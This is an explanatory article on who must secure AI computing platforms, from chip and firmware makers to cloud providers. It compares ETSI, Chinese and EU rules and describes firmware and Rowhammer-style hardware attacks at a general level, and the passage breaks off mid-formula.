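# Security duties of chip, firmware, operating system, framework and cloud providers for AI computing platforms

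## What is an AI computing platform, and what can go wrong on it?

An AI computing platform is the hardware and basic software on which organisations train and run machine-learning models (programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote). In a data centre, it is usually a server with an ordinary processor, several accelerators (processors built for the arithmetic of machine learning, such as GPUs), an operating system and the libraries that let programs use the accelerators. These parts usually come from different suppliers, including a chip maker, a server maker, a firmware company, an operating-system vendor, several software projects and often a cloud company. A mistake in any part can expose a model or the data it handles.

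ETSI's report *Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) formally describes the platform and lists the threats to it. ETSI is one of three standards organisations that the European Union officially recognises. Its later specification, *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), keeps the report's structure and reuses its threat analysis unchanged.

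### The three layers

In its 2023 report, ETSI defines an AI computing platform as one that provides computing, storage and networking for AI models and applications, and an environment to run them in. ETSI divides it into three layers.

The hardware layer holds the general-purpose processor (CPU), accelerators, memory, disks and network cards. Above it, the basic software layer contains the operating system, the accelerator maker's own libraries and the virtualisation software. Virtualisation divides one machine among several users, either as virtual machines, each with its own operating system, or as containers, which share one operating system but can access only their own files and processes. AI developers work with the top layer, which ETSI calls the application enabling layer. It contains machine-learning frameworks such as PyTorch, TensorFlow and MindSpore, which are used to build,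 load and run models, and the management software that coordinates clusters and cloud services. ETSI treats the two lower layers as the core of the platform and the top one as optional, because its contents vary by use and mostly do not depend on particular hardware.

ETSI's written description of the layers leaves out firmware, which is software that is stored in a device and runs before or beneath the operating system. Firmware belongs between the first two layers and has its own suppliers.

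| Layer | Part | Usual supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | CPU and accelerators | Chip makers such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA |
| Hardware | Circuit board and the assembled server | Server and board makers such as Dell, Supermicro and GIGABYTE |
| Between hardware and basic software | Start-up firmware | Specialists such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, whose code the board maker adapts |
| Basic software | Operating system, virtualisation | Operating-system vendors, open-source projects, cloud companies |
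| Basic software | Accelerator drivers and libraries | The maker of the accelerator |
| AI-facing software | Machine-learning frameworks | Open-source projects, often with a large technology company behind them |
| AI-facing software | Management software | Cloud companies, or the customer |

Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) gives a real example of this mixture. Researchers from the company Lava examined servers that published their status data on the internet. From one of them, they could identify a Dell server, its version of the Ubuntu operating system, its start-up firmware and its network adapter's firmware.

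### What there is to protect, and from whom

Suppose a hospital rents a server with eight GPUs from a cloud provider. The hospital uses it to run a diagnostic model, licensed from a medical software company, that reads patients' scans. The software company's main asset is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Anyone who copies them has the product. The hospital cares most about getting correct answers and protecting its queries, since each one contains a patient's scan. If it also adapts the model to its own archive of scans, the server holds training data too. To reconstruct how a wrong diagnosis came about, both parties need the logs, which record who sent what to the model and which version of the model answered.

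Four kinds of attacker might target these things. Outsiders can reach the server over the internet. Other tenants, meaning other customers of the same cloud provider, may have work on the same machine. Even if the hospital rents the whole server, it shares the provider's network and storage with them, and somebody else used the disks before it. Insiders at the hospital, the software company or the cloud provider hold legitimate accounts. The operator, here the cloud provider itself, administers the machine and has physical access to it. *Confidential computing*, a page by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), links growing interest in the risk from operators to organisations moving their processing out of their own data centres and so giving up direct control of their data.

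The parties also do not all trust one another. The software company has given its weights to a customer who could copy them, and the weights are on a machine owned by a third company. A security measure that satisfies the hospital may not protect the software company.

### ETSI's two threat tables

The first table in ETSI's 2023 report lists 16 threats to the platform itself, under seven headings that range from physical destruction to complete takeover. ETSI marks whether each threat harms models and data directly. Nine harm them indirectly, by giving the attacker a position on the platform from which to attack the models.

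One of the nine is tampering with firmware or other software on the platform, such as by planting code that steals information (No. 8). In another, an attacker alters the system clock (No. 7), which scrambles the order of events in the logs and can hide an intrusion from a later audit. Attacks by one tenant on another (No. 6) count as "insider manipulation" because the attacker starts from a virtual machine, container or device that it is authorized to use. For the hospital, "insiders" therefore include other customers of its cloud provider.

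Two further entries cover interfaces that anyone on the network can reach: unauthorised access through them (No. 3) and flooding them until the service fails (No. 12). The Lava researchers found both problems on a large scale. According to Help Net Security, scans between March and May 2026 found more than 2,000 servers running an NVIDIA tool that reports the temperature, load and errors of GPUs. None required a login. Together they reported on over 12,000 GPUs, worth an estimated $100 million and belonging to nearly 300 organisations. On about a quarter of the servers, the tool also exposed debugging functions that an outsider could use to exhaust its memory and crash it, and perhaps to slow down training or inference (using a trained model to answer queries) on the same machine. NVIDIA's official, unmodified version of the tool exposed these functions too, although the researchers had at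 first blamed careless operators. But the operators had put the tool on the open internet. At one cloud provider, Voltage Park, customers had installed every exposed copy. The supplier and the users therefore both contributed to the problem, which a table of threats does not show.

ETSI's second table lists 21 threats to the assets on the platform: eight to the model, six to the training data, five to the training scripts (the code that controls training), one to the test data and one to the inference data. Each entry gives the security goal that the attack defeats: confidentiality (nobody reads the asset without permission), integrity (nobody alters it unnoticed) or availability (it is there when needed).

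Several of these could happen to the hospital. An attacker might read the weights from memory while the model is running (No. 2), which encrypting the model file on disk does not prevent. If the hospital ends its contract without properly erasing the disks, somebody might recover the model from them (No. 5). An attacker who alters training data (No. 10) can make the model worse in general or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

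The tables have gaps, and ETSI warns that they are not exhaustive. The asset table lists patient queries once, as a target for eavesdropping (No. 16). Altering them in transit appears only in the platform table, under spoofed communications. Logs have no entry among the assets, although the report elsewhere proposes a service to protect them. A larger gap is that no entry describes a cloud provider misusing the control it already has. The nearest is the last threat in the platform table, an attacker who gains complete control by physical means or by deceiving people. ETSI declares remedies for that threat, and for physical destruction, out of scope because its subject is technical measures. The tables also do not estimate how likely any attack is or what it would cost to carry out, so a provider with a limited budget can use them as a checklist but not to set priorities.

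### The basic protections

Most of the defences against these threats combine a few ideas:

- Hash: a short number of fixed length that a program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, so comparing hashes reveals tampering.
- Digital signature: a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.
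- Encryption at rest: scrambling stored data, so that a thief who takes the hospital's disk cannot read it without the key.
- Encryption in transit: scrambling data while they cross a network, so that an eavesdropper between the hospital and the server learns nothing from them.
- Encryption in use: keeping data protected while a processor works on them. This is harder, because the processor needs the real values to compute with, and in practice it means that the chip encrypts or seals off the memory and decrypts the data only inside itself.
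- Root of trust: a part, usually hardware, that everyone trusts without further checking and from which all other checks start. NIST's *roots of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, has the phrase "a starting point that is implicitly trusted".
- Attestation: a signed statement from hardware about what hardware and software a machine is running. The hospital can check it before sending a single scan.
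- Trusted execution environment (TEE): an area that the hardware isolates, whose contents the operating system and the machine's operator are meant to be unable to read or alter.

The division of data into rest, transit and use comes from the industry. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2023), an association of companies that promotes TEEs, defines these states as data in storage, data crossing a network and data being processed. Protection for the first two is now common, and the Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls the third "the new frontier". The Consortium's remedy is confidential computing, which means running work inside a TEE that can attest to its own condition. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* ties both the TEE and its attestation to cryptographic keys linked to the processor, so installing software cannot add them to an existing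 chip.

### Why a flaw low down reaches everything above it

Software in each layer depends on the layers beneath it for things it cannot check for itself. A machine-learning framework gets its memory from the operating system, and firmware sets up the hardware and starts the operating system. Even if the hospital encrypts its disk, requires strong passwords and installs every update, an attacker whose code runs beneath the operating system can get around these protections. The server has to hold the decryption key in memory to use the disk, so the attacker can read the key there without breaking the encryption. The attacker can also load an altered operating system that reports nothing unusual.

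ETSI states in the 2023 report that attackers who compromise the platform control every application on it. This is roughly true of the lower layers but overstated for the upper ones. For example, the flaw in NVIDIA's monitoring tool let outsiders crash a service and see what hardware a server had, which is far less serious than letting them read a model's weights.

A case from October 2026 shows how much worse a fault near the bottom of the stack can be. Alex Matrosov of Anthropic and Dan Holmes of Google found a flaw in TianoCore EDK II, the open-source code from which most firmware companies build the start-up firmware of servers. Infobae's *Investigadores de Google y Anthropic detectaron falla de seguridad* (2026) reports that the faulty code was 16 years old and belonged to the part that lets a machine start over a network. It did not limit the length of an incoming message, which let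 an attacker run code before Secure Boot took effect. Secure Boot, a start-up process that refuses to run any component without a valid signature, is ETSI's main remedy for tampered firmware and software. The flaw received a severity score of 9.5 out of 10, although the attack works only while a server is starting over the network, and an attacker who does not know the exact firmware version can do little more than make the start-up hang.

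Accounts differ on how long the damage lasts. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* warns that reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk would not help. Infobae's more precise account is that the malicious code runs once and does not survive by itself, but that one run may be enough to install something that does.

Repair is slow because many suppliers are involved. AMI, Insyde and Phoenix all build on EDK II, as does Microsoft's hardened variant, so each company has to correct its own product and get the new firmware to its customers. TechRadar knew of no attacks in the wild. But the two researchers had planned to keep the details private until January 2027, and AMI apparently published a fix, with a description of the flaw, months earlier, so attackers can now study the fix while most servers remain unpatched.

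An attacker can also start at a higher layer and work down. The board maker GIGABYTE confirmed a fault in firmware it gets from AMI, in a notice from CERT/CC (2026), a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. Someone who already had full rights on the operating system could bypass Secure Boot and then read and write any part of the machine's physical memory. GIGABYTE's fix was to add AMI's patch to its own firmware, which customers then have to install. The hospital in the example would depend on its cloud provider to install the update, and might never learn whether the provider had done so.

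Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to switch the machine on and off, view its screen remotely and replace its firmware. InfoQ (2026) reports researchers' warnings that, because the controller works independently of the main operating system, an attacker who takes it over could remain there after the owner reinstalls everything else. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a flaw in the company's own boards that could let an attacker who already has administrator rights on the controller compromise it permanently. The flaw was found by employees of CoreWeave, a cloud company with its own team of testers, which a hospital renting one server does not have.

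Attackers can also exploit the hardware beneath the firmware. *GPUBreach* (2026) used electrical interference between neighbouring memory cells on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 to give a program privileges it should not have had. *GPUThor* (2026) reached protected CPU memory from the same model of GPU with error correction switched on. Changing settings in PyTorch or Ubuntu cannot repair a flaw in a memory chip. With TEEs, customers no longer have to trust the operating system or the operator, but they still have to trust the processor and the company that made it.

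## Who says what each provider must do, and how binding is it?

Technical standards give the most detailed descriptions of what a platform's suppliers should do, but a company may ignore them unless a contract or law requires it to follow them. In the EU, two laws impose security duties directly. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of hardware and software, and the AI Act applies to companies that supply certain AI systems and models. Neither applies to a company merely because it rents out servers.

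### ETSI's move from advice to requirements

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement that a product must meet before anyone can claim it conforms, while "should" marks a recommendation that a product can conform without following. Even a "shall" does not oblige a company to adopt the standard.

ETSI's 2023 report contains no requirements for a company to conform to. Its list of defined verbs omits "shall", the verb that marks a requirement, and according to a disclaimer on the first page, the report represents only the views of the members who took part in one industry group.

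An ETSI technical committee then wrote the 2026 specification, TS 104 033. ETSI dates the first draft in this format to December 2023 and publication to May 2026. The specification has general requirements, which protect the platform itself, and services that the platform offers users to protect their models and data. Two of the services are not on the 2023 list. One protects models and data while they are being processed, and the other provides a model bill of materials (model BoM), a record of what went into a model.

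In March 2026, two months before publication, the committee changed "shall" to "should" throughout the annex on the platform's internal components. These include the root of trust, the TEE and the hardware unique key, a secret fixed in a chip at manufacture and used to derive other keys. As a result, ETSI only recommends the hardware parts it describes for secure boot, though secure boot itself is mandatory. A separate security chip is one way to comply.

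### The main duties

ETSI wrote the specification for "designers of AI computing platforms". That could mean a server maker, a cloud company that builds its own machines, or an accelerator maker that sells complete systems. ETSI does not assign duties to specific kinds of vendor, such as chip makers or firmware companies, so the last two columns of this table are inferences, mostly from where the relevant components are located.

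| Duty | Strength | Layer | Provider best placed to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | Shall | Hardware and firmware | Chip maker for the first code that runs, then firmware and server makers |
| Debug ports disabled after manufacture | Shall | Hardware | Chip and board makers |
| No remote access to the root account, which has unlimited rights | Shall | Basic software | Operating-system vendor for the default setting, then whoever administers the machine |
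| Data protected on their way to and from the platform | Shall | Basic software | Operating-system vendor and cloud provider |
| Models and datasets kept confidential in storage | Shall | All three | Cloud provider, using hardware and software from others |
| Isolated environment for processing models and data | Shall | Hardware and basic software | Chip maker and maker of the virtualisation software |
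| Tenants isolated from one another on a shared accelerator | Shall | Hardware and basic software | Accelerator maker, with the cloud provider setting the limits |
| That isolation built into the hardware | Should | Hardware | Accelerator maker |
| Interrupted training recovered | Shall | AI-facing software, with alerts from below | Framework makers and cloud provider |
| Logs protected from unauthorised access | Shall | AI-facing software | Cloud provider |
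| Logs protected from alteration | Should | AI-facing software | Cloud provider |
| A model's integrity checked before use | Should | AI-facing software | Framework makers |
| Intrusions and unusual behaviour detected | Should | Basic software | Operating-system vendor and cloud provider |
| Attacks on inference detected | Should | AI-facing software | Cloud provider or the customer |
| Model BoM service | Should | AI-facing software, with keys held in hardware | Cloud provider and framework makers |

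Some of these choices leave the hospital exposed. A conforming platform must refuse altered firmware, but it may load an altered diagnostic model without checking it. It must also control who can open the logs, but an administrator with that access might still rewrite an entry unnoticed. ETSI recommends, but again does not require, a way to prevent or reveal such changes.

Another weakness is that ETSI's rules protect a tenant's data less strictly from the cloud provider than from other tenants. They require that no tenant can ever read another's content, but only recommend that tenants manage their own encryption keys. If the provider keeps the hospital's keys, it can decrypt the scans in storage and still conform.

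Most of the duties to detect attacks, such as monitoring network traffic and checking important files for suspicious changes, are also recommendations. The exception is training, where the recovery service must detect problems in the chips, servers and network, and resume training once the platform is working again.

The model BoM service is optional. A platform that offers it must accept information about a model, protect the keys used to prove that the information is genuine, and return a proof that others can check later.

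### What could an assessor check?

An assessor can test several of the duties from outside, for example by checking whether the platform blocks attempts to log in remotely as root, connect to a debug port, or start the server with an unsigned component.

For a platform's internal design, ETSI describes 15 "reference points", the connections through which components pass keys, alerts and other data to one another. One of them carries the processor's hardware unique key to the security functions inside its TEE. ETSI calls these reference points "not testable" and advisory, and it allows a vendor to combine components. This is reasonable, since few chip makers would redesign a product to match ETSI's design. But a buyer can learn from a claim of conformity only what a platform does, and little about how its parts work together. Nor can the buyer assume that one maker's accelerator will work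 with another maker's root of trust because both follow TS 104 033.

ETSI clearly requires a service that isolates tenants on an accelerator, but it puts the detailed conditions, such as exclusive use of allocated resources and a fixed quota for each tenant, in paragraphs labelled as examples. By convention, examples in a standard illustrate requirements and do not add to them, so a supplier could argue that the conditions are optional, even though each uses the word "shall". A customer who wants these conditions should write them into the contract.

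Security updates are a more serious case. The main list of requirements does not oblige anyone to supply updates or accept reports of flaws, although the firmware faults of 2026 show how important both are. These duties come from another ETSI standard, EN 303 645, which sets a security baseline for connected consumer devices. ETSI states that this baseline also applies to AI computing platforms, and reproduces its checklist in an annex that is a binding part of the specification. But ETSI also lists EN 303 645 among references that are "not required for conformance", which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the baseline applies.

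ETSI's main text marks the ban on universal default passwords as not applicable to AI platforms, but the checklist in the annex makes the same ban mandatory wherever a device uses passwords. ETSI appears to have copied the checklist with few changes, since its conditions still refer to "the consumer IoT device".

A supplier that declares conformity should therefore state which clauses it has met and how it tested them. If it cited only TS 104 033, the hospital would have to guess about updates.

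### EN 304 223 and its five roles

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) covers whole AI systems and assigns duties to named roles. Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* traces the standard's predecessor to a UK public consultation on a code of practice, and one definition in the standard still refers to "the voluntary Code".

EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, which has a higher status than a technical specification. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. This deadline applies only to the standards bodies, and companies do not have to follow the standard.

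ETSI defines five roles, and one organisation can hold several:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system. In the example, this is the medical software company, and also the hospital if it adapts the model to its own scans.
- System Operators deploy the system in their own infrastructure or maintain it, as the hospital does.
- Data Custodians control permissions for the data and look after their integrity. The hospital has this role for its archive of scans.
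- End-users are the employees or consumers who use the system, such as the hospital's radiologists.
- Affected entities are people and other technologies that the system may affect without their ever using it.

None of the roles describes a maker of chips, firmware, operating systems or frameworks. A cloud provider counts as a System Operator if it sells a service for deploying models, but it fits the definition poorly if it only rents out servers.

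The ETSI standard addresses these suppliers indirectly, through duties on their customers. Developers and System Operators must investigate an outside provider before working with it, and should ensure that it follows the standard. They must also assess the AI-specific risks of any external component they use. Their contracts with cloud companies should support the standard's infrastructure requirements, which include access controls, a published policy for reporting flaws, and a tested plan for handling incidents. A hospital, for example, can propose such terms to a cloud provider, but is unlikely to be able to negotiate with the GPU's manufacturer.

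The two ETSI standards fit together in places. EN 304 223 requires Developers to publish hashes of the model components they release, and TS 104 033 recommends that the platform check a model before using it. If the software company and the platform both do this, the hospital can find out that somebody has replaced the model's weights. But the software company could meet its requirement even if the platform never checks the hash.

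The standards also disagree about the platform's role. In TS 104 033, ETSI maps the platform as a whole to the role of System Operator. This suits a cloud company that runs the platform as a service, but it makes little sense for a chip maker, which neither deploys the hospital's model nor maintains the system. Assessors can use a companion ETSI document to evaluate systems against EN 304 223, but TS 104 033 refers to no equivalent for platforms.

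### China's GB/T 45958-2025

China's national standard *GB/T 45958-2025* (Ge, Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a security framework for AI computing platforms in data centres and at the network's edge. It has almost the same title as ETSI's 2023 report on the same subject. Chinese authorities issued the standard on 1 August 2025, and it took effect on 1 February 2026. Huawei is listed first among its many drafting organisations, which also include telecom operators, universities, research institutes of the Ministry of Public Security, and the AI chip company Enflame.

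GB/T 45958 is a recommended national standard. "GB" stands for *guobiao* (national standard) and "T" for *tuijian* (recommended), while mandatory national standards have "GB" alone. CCSA (2026), a Chinese communications standards association, calls another GB/T document, on metro platform screen doors, a "recommended national standard". "In force" therefore means only that GB/T 45958 is the current standard. This is easy to miss in policy databases. Digital Policy Alert, for example, files it under "cybersecurity regulation" in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Computing Platforms*.

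ETSI's TS 104 033 is for designers, whereas the Chinese standard *GB/T 45958-2025* also applies to a platform's construction, use, and operation and maintenance. The Chinese standard divides security functions among a resource layer, a scheduling layer and an application support layer. A separate chapter on management covers topics such as identities, logs, monitoring, audits and personal information.

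The standard also gives responsibilities to four roles: platform provider, data provider, model provider and application provider. This is closer to a division of labour than anything in TS 104 033. But "platform provider" is a single role, so the chip maker, firmware company and cloud company would still have to agree among themselves who does what.

The Chinese standard's emphasis seems to have changed during drafting. Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Information Security Framework* describes a draft from May 2023, three months after ETSI's report, that covered much the same topics as that report: security functions, mechanisms, modules and service interfaces. The published standard has chapters on management and responsibilities, but none on modules or interfaces. The titles and the early outline suggest, but do not prove, that the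 two projects influenced each other.

A recommended standard can still gain force when a customer requires it in a contract or a regulator uses it to judge whether a company has obeyed a more general law. SESEC's *China Advances Cybersecurity with Several New Standards and Revisions* describes the responsible committee, TC260, as building a system of standards to support the Cybersecurity Law and related legislation. GB/T 45958 incorporates GB/T 22239, another recommended standard, which sets the baseline for a protection scheme that the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to follow. A Chinese data centre may therefore be less free to ignore parts of the framework than its recommended status suggests.

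How binding these standards are in practice is harder to judge. CSET, an American research centre, doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures in another recommended standard, given fierce competition in China's AI industry. It says so in a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). That standard covers chatbots and similar services, so the doubt applies only partly to computing platforms.

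Unlike the two ETSI standards, some of China's documents are specifically for chip makers. TC260 adopted a practice guide on the security functions of AI accelerators on 12 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CSAC, an industry association, issued the *Technical Specification for Security of Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Chips in Data Centers* (2025), which took effect on 28 May 2026. Its number, T/CSAC 024, begins with a different "T", which marks a standard issued by an association rather than the state. These standards are also voluntary.

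### The Cyber Resilience Act: duties on manufacturers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, is binding law. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, when a company supplies them commercially on the EU market. Processors, accelerators, servers, commercial firmware and commercial operating systems can therefore fall under it, including components sold separately, wherever their makers are based.

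Article 13 requires a manufacturer to assess the security risks of its product and design the product accordingly. It must also handle flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and generally provide security updates free of charge. An annex to the Act requires the manufacturer to keep a list of the product's software components.

The manufacturer that sells the finished product is responsible for all of it, including parts it buys in, and a supplier that markets its own component is responsible for that component as well. TS 104 033 leaves this division of responsibility open. When GIGABYTE builds AMI's firmware into a board, for example, it must take care that the firmware does not make the board insecure, and it must tell AMI if it finds a flaw in the firmware.

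Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaching the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duty also covers older products, but the other duties generally apply to them only if somebody substantially modifies them after the 2027 date. A maker that put a server on the market in 2026 will therefore not become legally required to update it in 2027. Most of the machines affected by the EDK II flaw are also older products that the update duty will not cover.

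The Act sets security goals and mostly leaves the technical means to the manufacturer. For example, a product must protect its data and programs from unauthorised changes, but the Act does not require secure boot. Some products face stricter checks. Operating systems, boot managers and processors with security functions are classed as "important", and their makers can assess their own products only if they apply suitable official standards or certification schemes. Hypervisors (programs that run virtual machines) and container runtimes are in a higher class that generally needs an outside assessment.

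Three kinds of supplier partly or wholly escape:

- Cloud providers. Renting out a server is a service, not the sale of a product. The Act covers remote processing only where a product's maker is responsible for it and the product needs it to function. Cloud companies instead have duties to manage risks and report incidents under national laws based on another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive.
- Open-source projects. Software that nobody supplies commercially is outside the Act, which probably excludes much of the work on machine-learning frameworks. A foundation that gives lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use has lighter duties as a "steward" and faces no fines. The PyTorch Foundation looks like such a body. A company that sells a product containing PyTorch is a manufacturer and answers for the whole product.
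- Companies that build hardware for themselves. A cloud company that designs an accelerator and uses it only in its own data centres has arguably never placed it on the market. Customers would then rent time on a chip to which the Act does not apply.

The hospital's diagnostic software is outside the Act for a different reason, because EU medical device law already covers it.

### The AI Act: Articles 15 and 55

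The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, frames its duties around AI systems and models rather than the machines they run on. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security measures must address poisoned training data, tampered models, inputs designed to cause errors, and attacks on confidentiality.

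The duty falls on the "provider", which the Act defines as the company that develops the AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. In the example, this is the medical software company, if its product needs an outside assessment under medical device law. ETSI notes in EN 304 223 that the standard's Developers can be providers under the Act, and that its System Operators can become providers by changing a system. The hospital should therefore take legal advice before adapting the model.

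Article 15 and TS 104 033 do not always match. For example, TS 104 033 only recommends that the platform detect attacks on inference, but the software company may need that detection to comply with Article 15. It would then have to buy a platform that offers detection or build its own.

The law affects suppliers of the lower layers through contracts. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with suppliers whose tools, services or components it uses. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. These suppliers could include a cloud company or an accelerator maker. Free and open-source tools are exempt, so the developers of an open-source framework don't need such an agreement with the provider.

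The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Suppliers should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

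Of the provisions discussed here, Article 55 comes closest to regulating an AI data centre, but it places the duty on the model company. If that company rents its servers, it has to obtain enough protection from the cloud provider by contract. A cloud company that trains and releases a model covered by Article 55 is directly responsible.

### Does following a standard count in law?

EU law gives special weight to "harmonised standards", which are European standards that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows one, its product has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

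TS 104 033 does not qualify for legal recognition under the AI Act because a technical specification is not legally a European standard. ETSI also gives no warranty that the document "conforms to any law". EN 304 223 is a European standard, but that alone is not enough. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian standards body's entry for its national edition, lists "None" under related directives or regulations. The Commission gave the main task of writing standards for the Act to two other organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Cadzow reports that ETSI has compared its own work with the Act's needs to find gaps, but this comparison does not give the work legal recognition. GB/T 45958 has no formal status in the EU.

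The Commission has asked all three European standards bodies for harmonised standards under the Cyber Resilience Act, including separate ones for operating systems and boot managers. These will matter more to the makers of such products than TS 104 033. If a high-risk AI system is a product covered by both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, meeting the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can count as meeting those in Article 15 of the AI Act.

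The voluntary standards still have some legal use. Both EU laws require technical documentation, in which a company that has not applied harmonised standards must describe its own solutions and any other standards it followed. A firmware maker could cite TS 104 033 as evidence of careful work, but it would still have to show that the work meets the law's requirements.

If the hospital's contract with its cloud provider requires secure boot, isolated accelerators and updates within a set time, the provider is bound by those duties even if no standard requires them. The hospital could also use the contract to make ETSI's weaker recommendations binding, especially those on checking models before use and protecting logs from alteration. But it has a contract only with the cloud provider, so for a flaw in the firmware or the GPU it has to rely on the provider's own agreements with the companies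 that made them. Industry groups such as the Coalition for Secure AI and the Cloud Security Alliance offer voluntary guidance on dividing duties between cloud providers and customers.

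## What should chip makers build into processors and accelerators?

The hospital has no contract with the company that made its GPUs, but many of the protections on its server depend on parts that only a chip maker can supply. For example, a secret key has to go into a chip at the factory, and a processor needs trustworthy code to run as soon as it powers on. ETSI's 2026 specification describes most of these parts separately for the host (the server's CPU and main circuit board) and the accelerator.

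### The parts ETSI places in hardware

ETSI divides the work of a root of trust between two components. The first holds the initial boot code, which a processor runs before anything else. This code checks the next piece of software and starts it, that piece checks the one after, and so on. An attacker who could change the initial code could switch off every later check, so ETSI wants nobody to be able to tamper with it and expects makers to put it inside the processor. Makers usually store it in read-only memory, which also prevents them from correcting their own mistakes, a good reason to keep the code short.

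The second component, which ETSI calls the "hardware based root of trust", records which firmware and software the machine has started. It stores their hashes, protects them from deletion and reports them on request. In the host it is usually on the motherboard, and in an accelerator it is on the chip or the card.

ETSI describes two ways to use the hardware unique key (HUK), the secret that the maker fixes in the chip. A chip can compute other keys from it, by putting the HUK and a label through a one-way function F:

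disk key = F(HUK, "disk")
log key = F(HUK, "log")

An attacker who obtains the disk key cannot use it to work out the HUK or the log key. The chip can also use the HUK to encrypt keys from elsewhere, so that they can be kept in ordinary storage. Only authorised components should be able to read the HUK. Nobody can change it after manufacture, so a leak compromises the chip permanently. A maker that keeps copies of its chips' HUKs therefore makes its factory a very attractive target for attackers.

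ETSI's description of the accelerator's hardware unique key (HUK) says the key communicates with the accelerator's own trusted execution environment (TEE), but its list of connections shows the key going to the host's TEE. The list is in error and designers should not follow it, because sending the key to the host would take the secret out of the chip it identifies.

Engineers use debug ports, most often through a standard called JTAG, to stop a processor and inspect its memory during development. Somebody with physical access to the server could use an open port to do the same. ETSI requires makers to disable "external physical interfaces" such as JTAG ports after manufacture. This presumably covers only ports with no use in normal operation. Read literally, it would also include the network socket, but ETSI's next requirement limits who may use the physical interface, which would be pointless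 if none remained open.

The last part is a fault monitor, which checks whether the CPU, memory, accelerators and network card are working properly and alerts other components if they are not. For accelerators, ETSI recommends tracking readings such as temperature and power, and automatically slowing the accelerator or moving its work elsewhere if the readings look wrong. The monitor is mainly meant to keep machines running, but some hardware attacks also show up as faults.

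ETSI requires closed debug ports and secure boot, the chain of checks that begins with the initial boot code. Platforms that train models must also detect faults at chip level. But ETSI only recommends the specific boot, key and monitoring parts described here, so a maker can meet the secure boot and fault detection requirements with a different design.

### Why the accelerator needs its own set

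An accelerator is almost a second computer. As *GPUBreach* explains, an NVIDIA GPU contains a small management processor with its own firmware, which starts the card and allocates its resources. The GPU also has its own memory and its own rules about which program may use which part of it. Secure boot on the host checks the host's firmware and operating system, but it does not check the code running inside the card. A server with eight GPUs therefore needs nine sets of these parts, one for the host and one for each GPU. If the hospital's model is spread across all eight GPUs, one compromised card could expose part of it.

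A compromised accelerator also endangers the host, because it can read and write the host's memory without involving the CPU in each transfer. Servers have a hardware filter, the IOMMU, that restricts a device to the parts of memory it needs. The filter helps only if it is switched on, and it cannot stop a device from misusing the memory it is allowed to reach.

The accelerator's HUK has a further use, which is to tie an encrypted model to one particular card.

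Most of these parts either confirm that a machine started in a good state or protect its secrets, but they do not stop data in memory from changing afterwards. If the platform checks the hospital's model and a weight changes an hour later, the diagnosis may be wrong even though the check was correct. ETSI requires an isolated environment that keeps models and data intact during processing, but its list of hardware components does not include error correction for memory, so chip makers decide whether to build it in. A series of attacks since 2025 has shown how important that decision is.

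### Rowhammer, and what one flipped bit can do

The main memory of a computer or GPU is DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The charges leak, so the memory has to refresh them many times a second. The bits are arranged in rows, and each time a program reads from a row, the neighbouring rows lose a little charge. If a program reads the same rows often enough before the next refresh, bits in a neighbouring row can flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Ordinary access controls do not prevent this because the program never accesses the row it corrupts.

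Researchers have known about the effect in CPU memory for over a decade, and it has become easier to trigger as manufacturers have made cells smaller. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed for a first bit flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Memory makers responded with circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. These circuits can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly overwhelmed them.

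The harm depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent *e* and ten for a fraction *f*. For ordinary values, the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)
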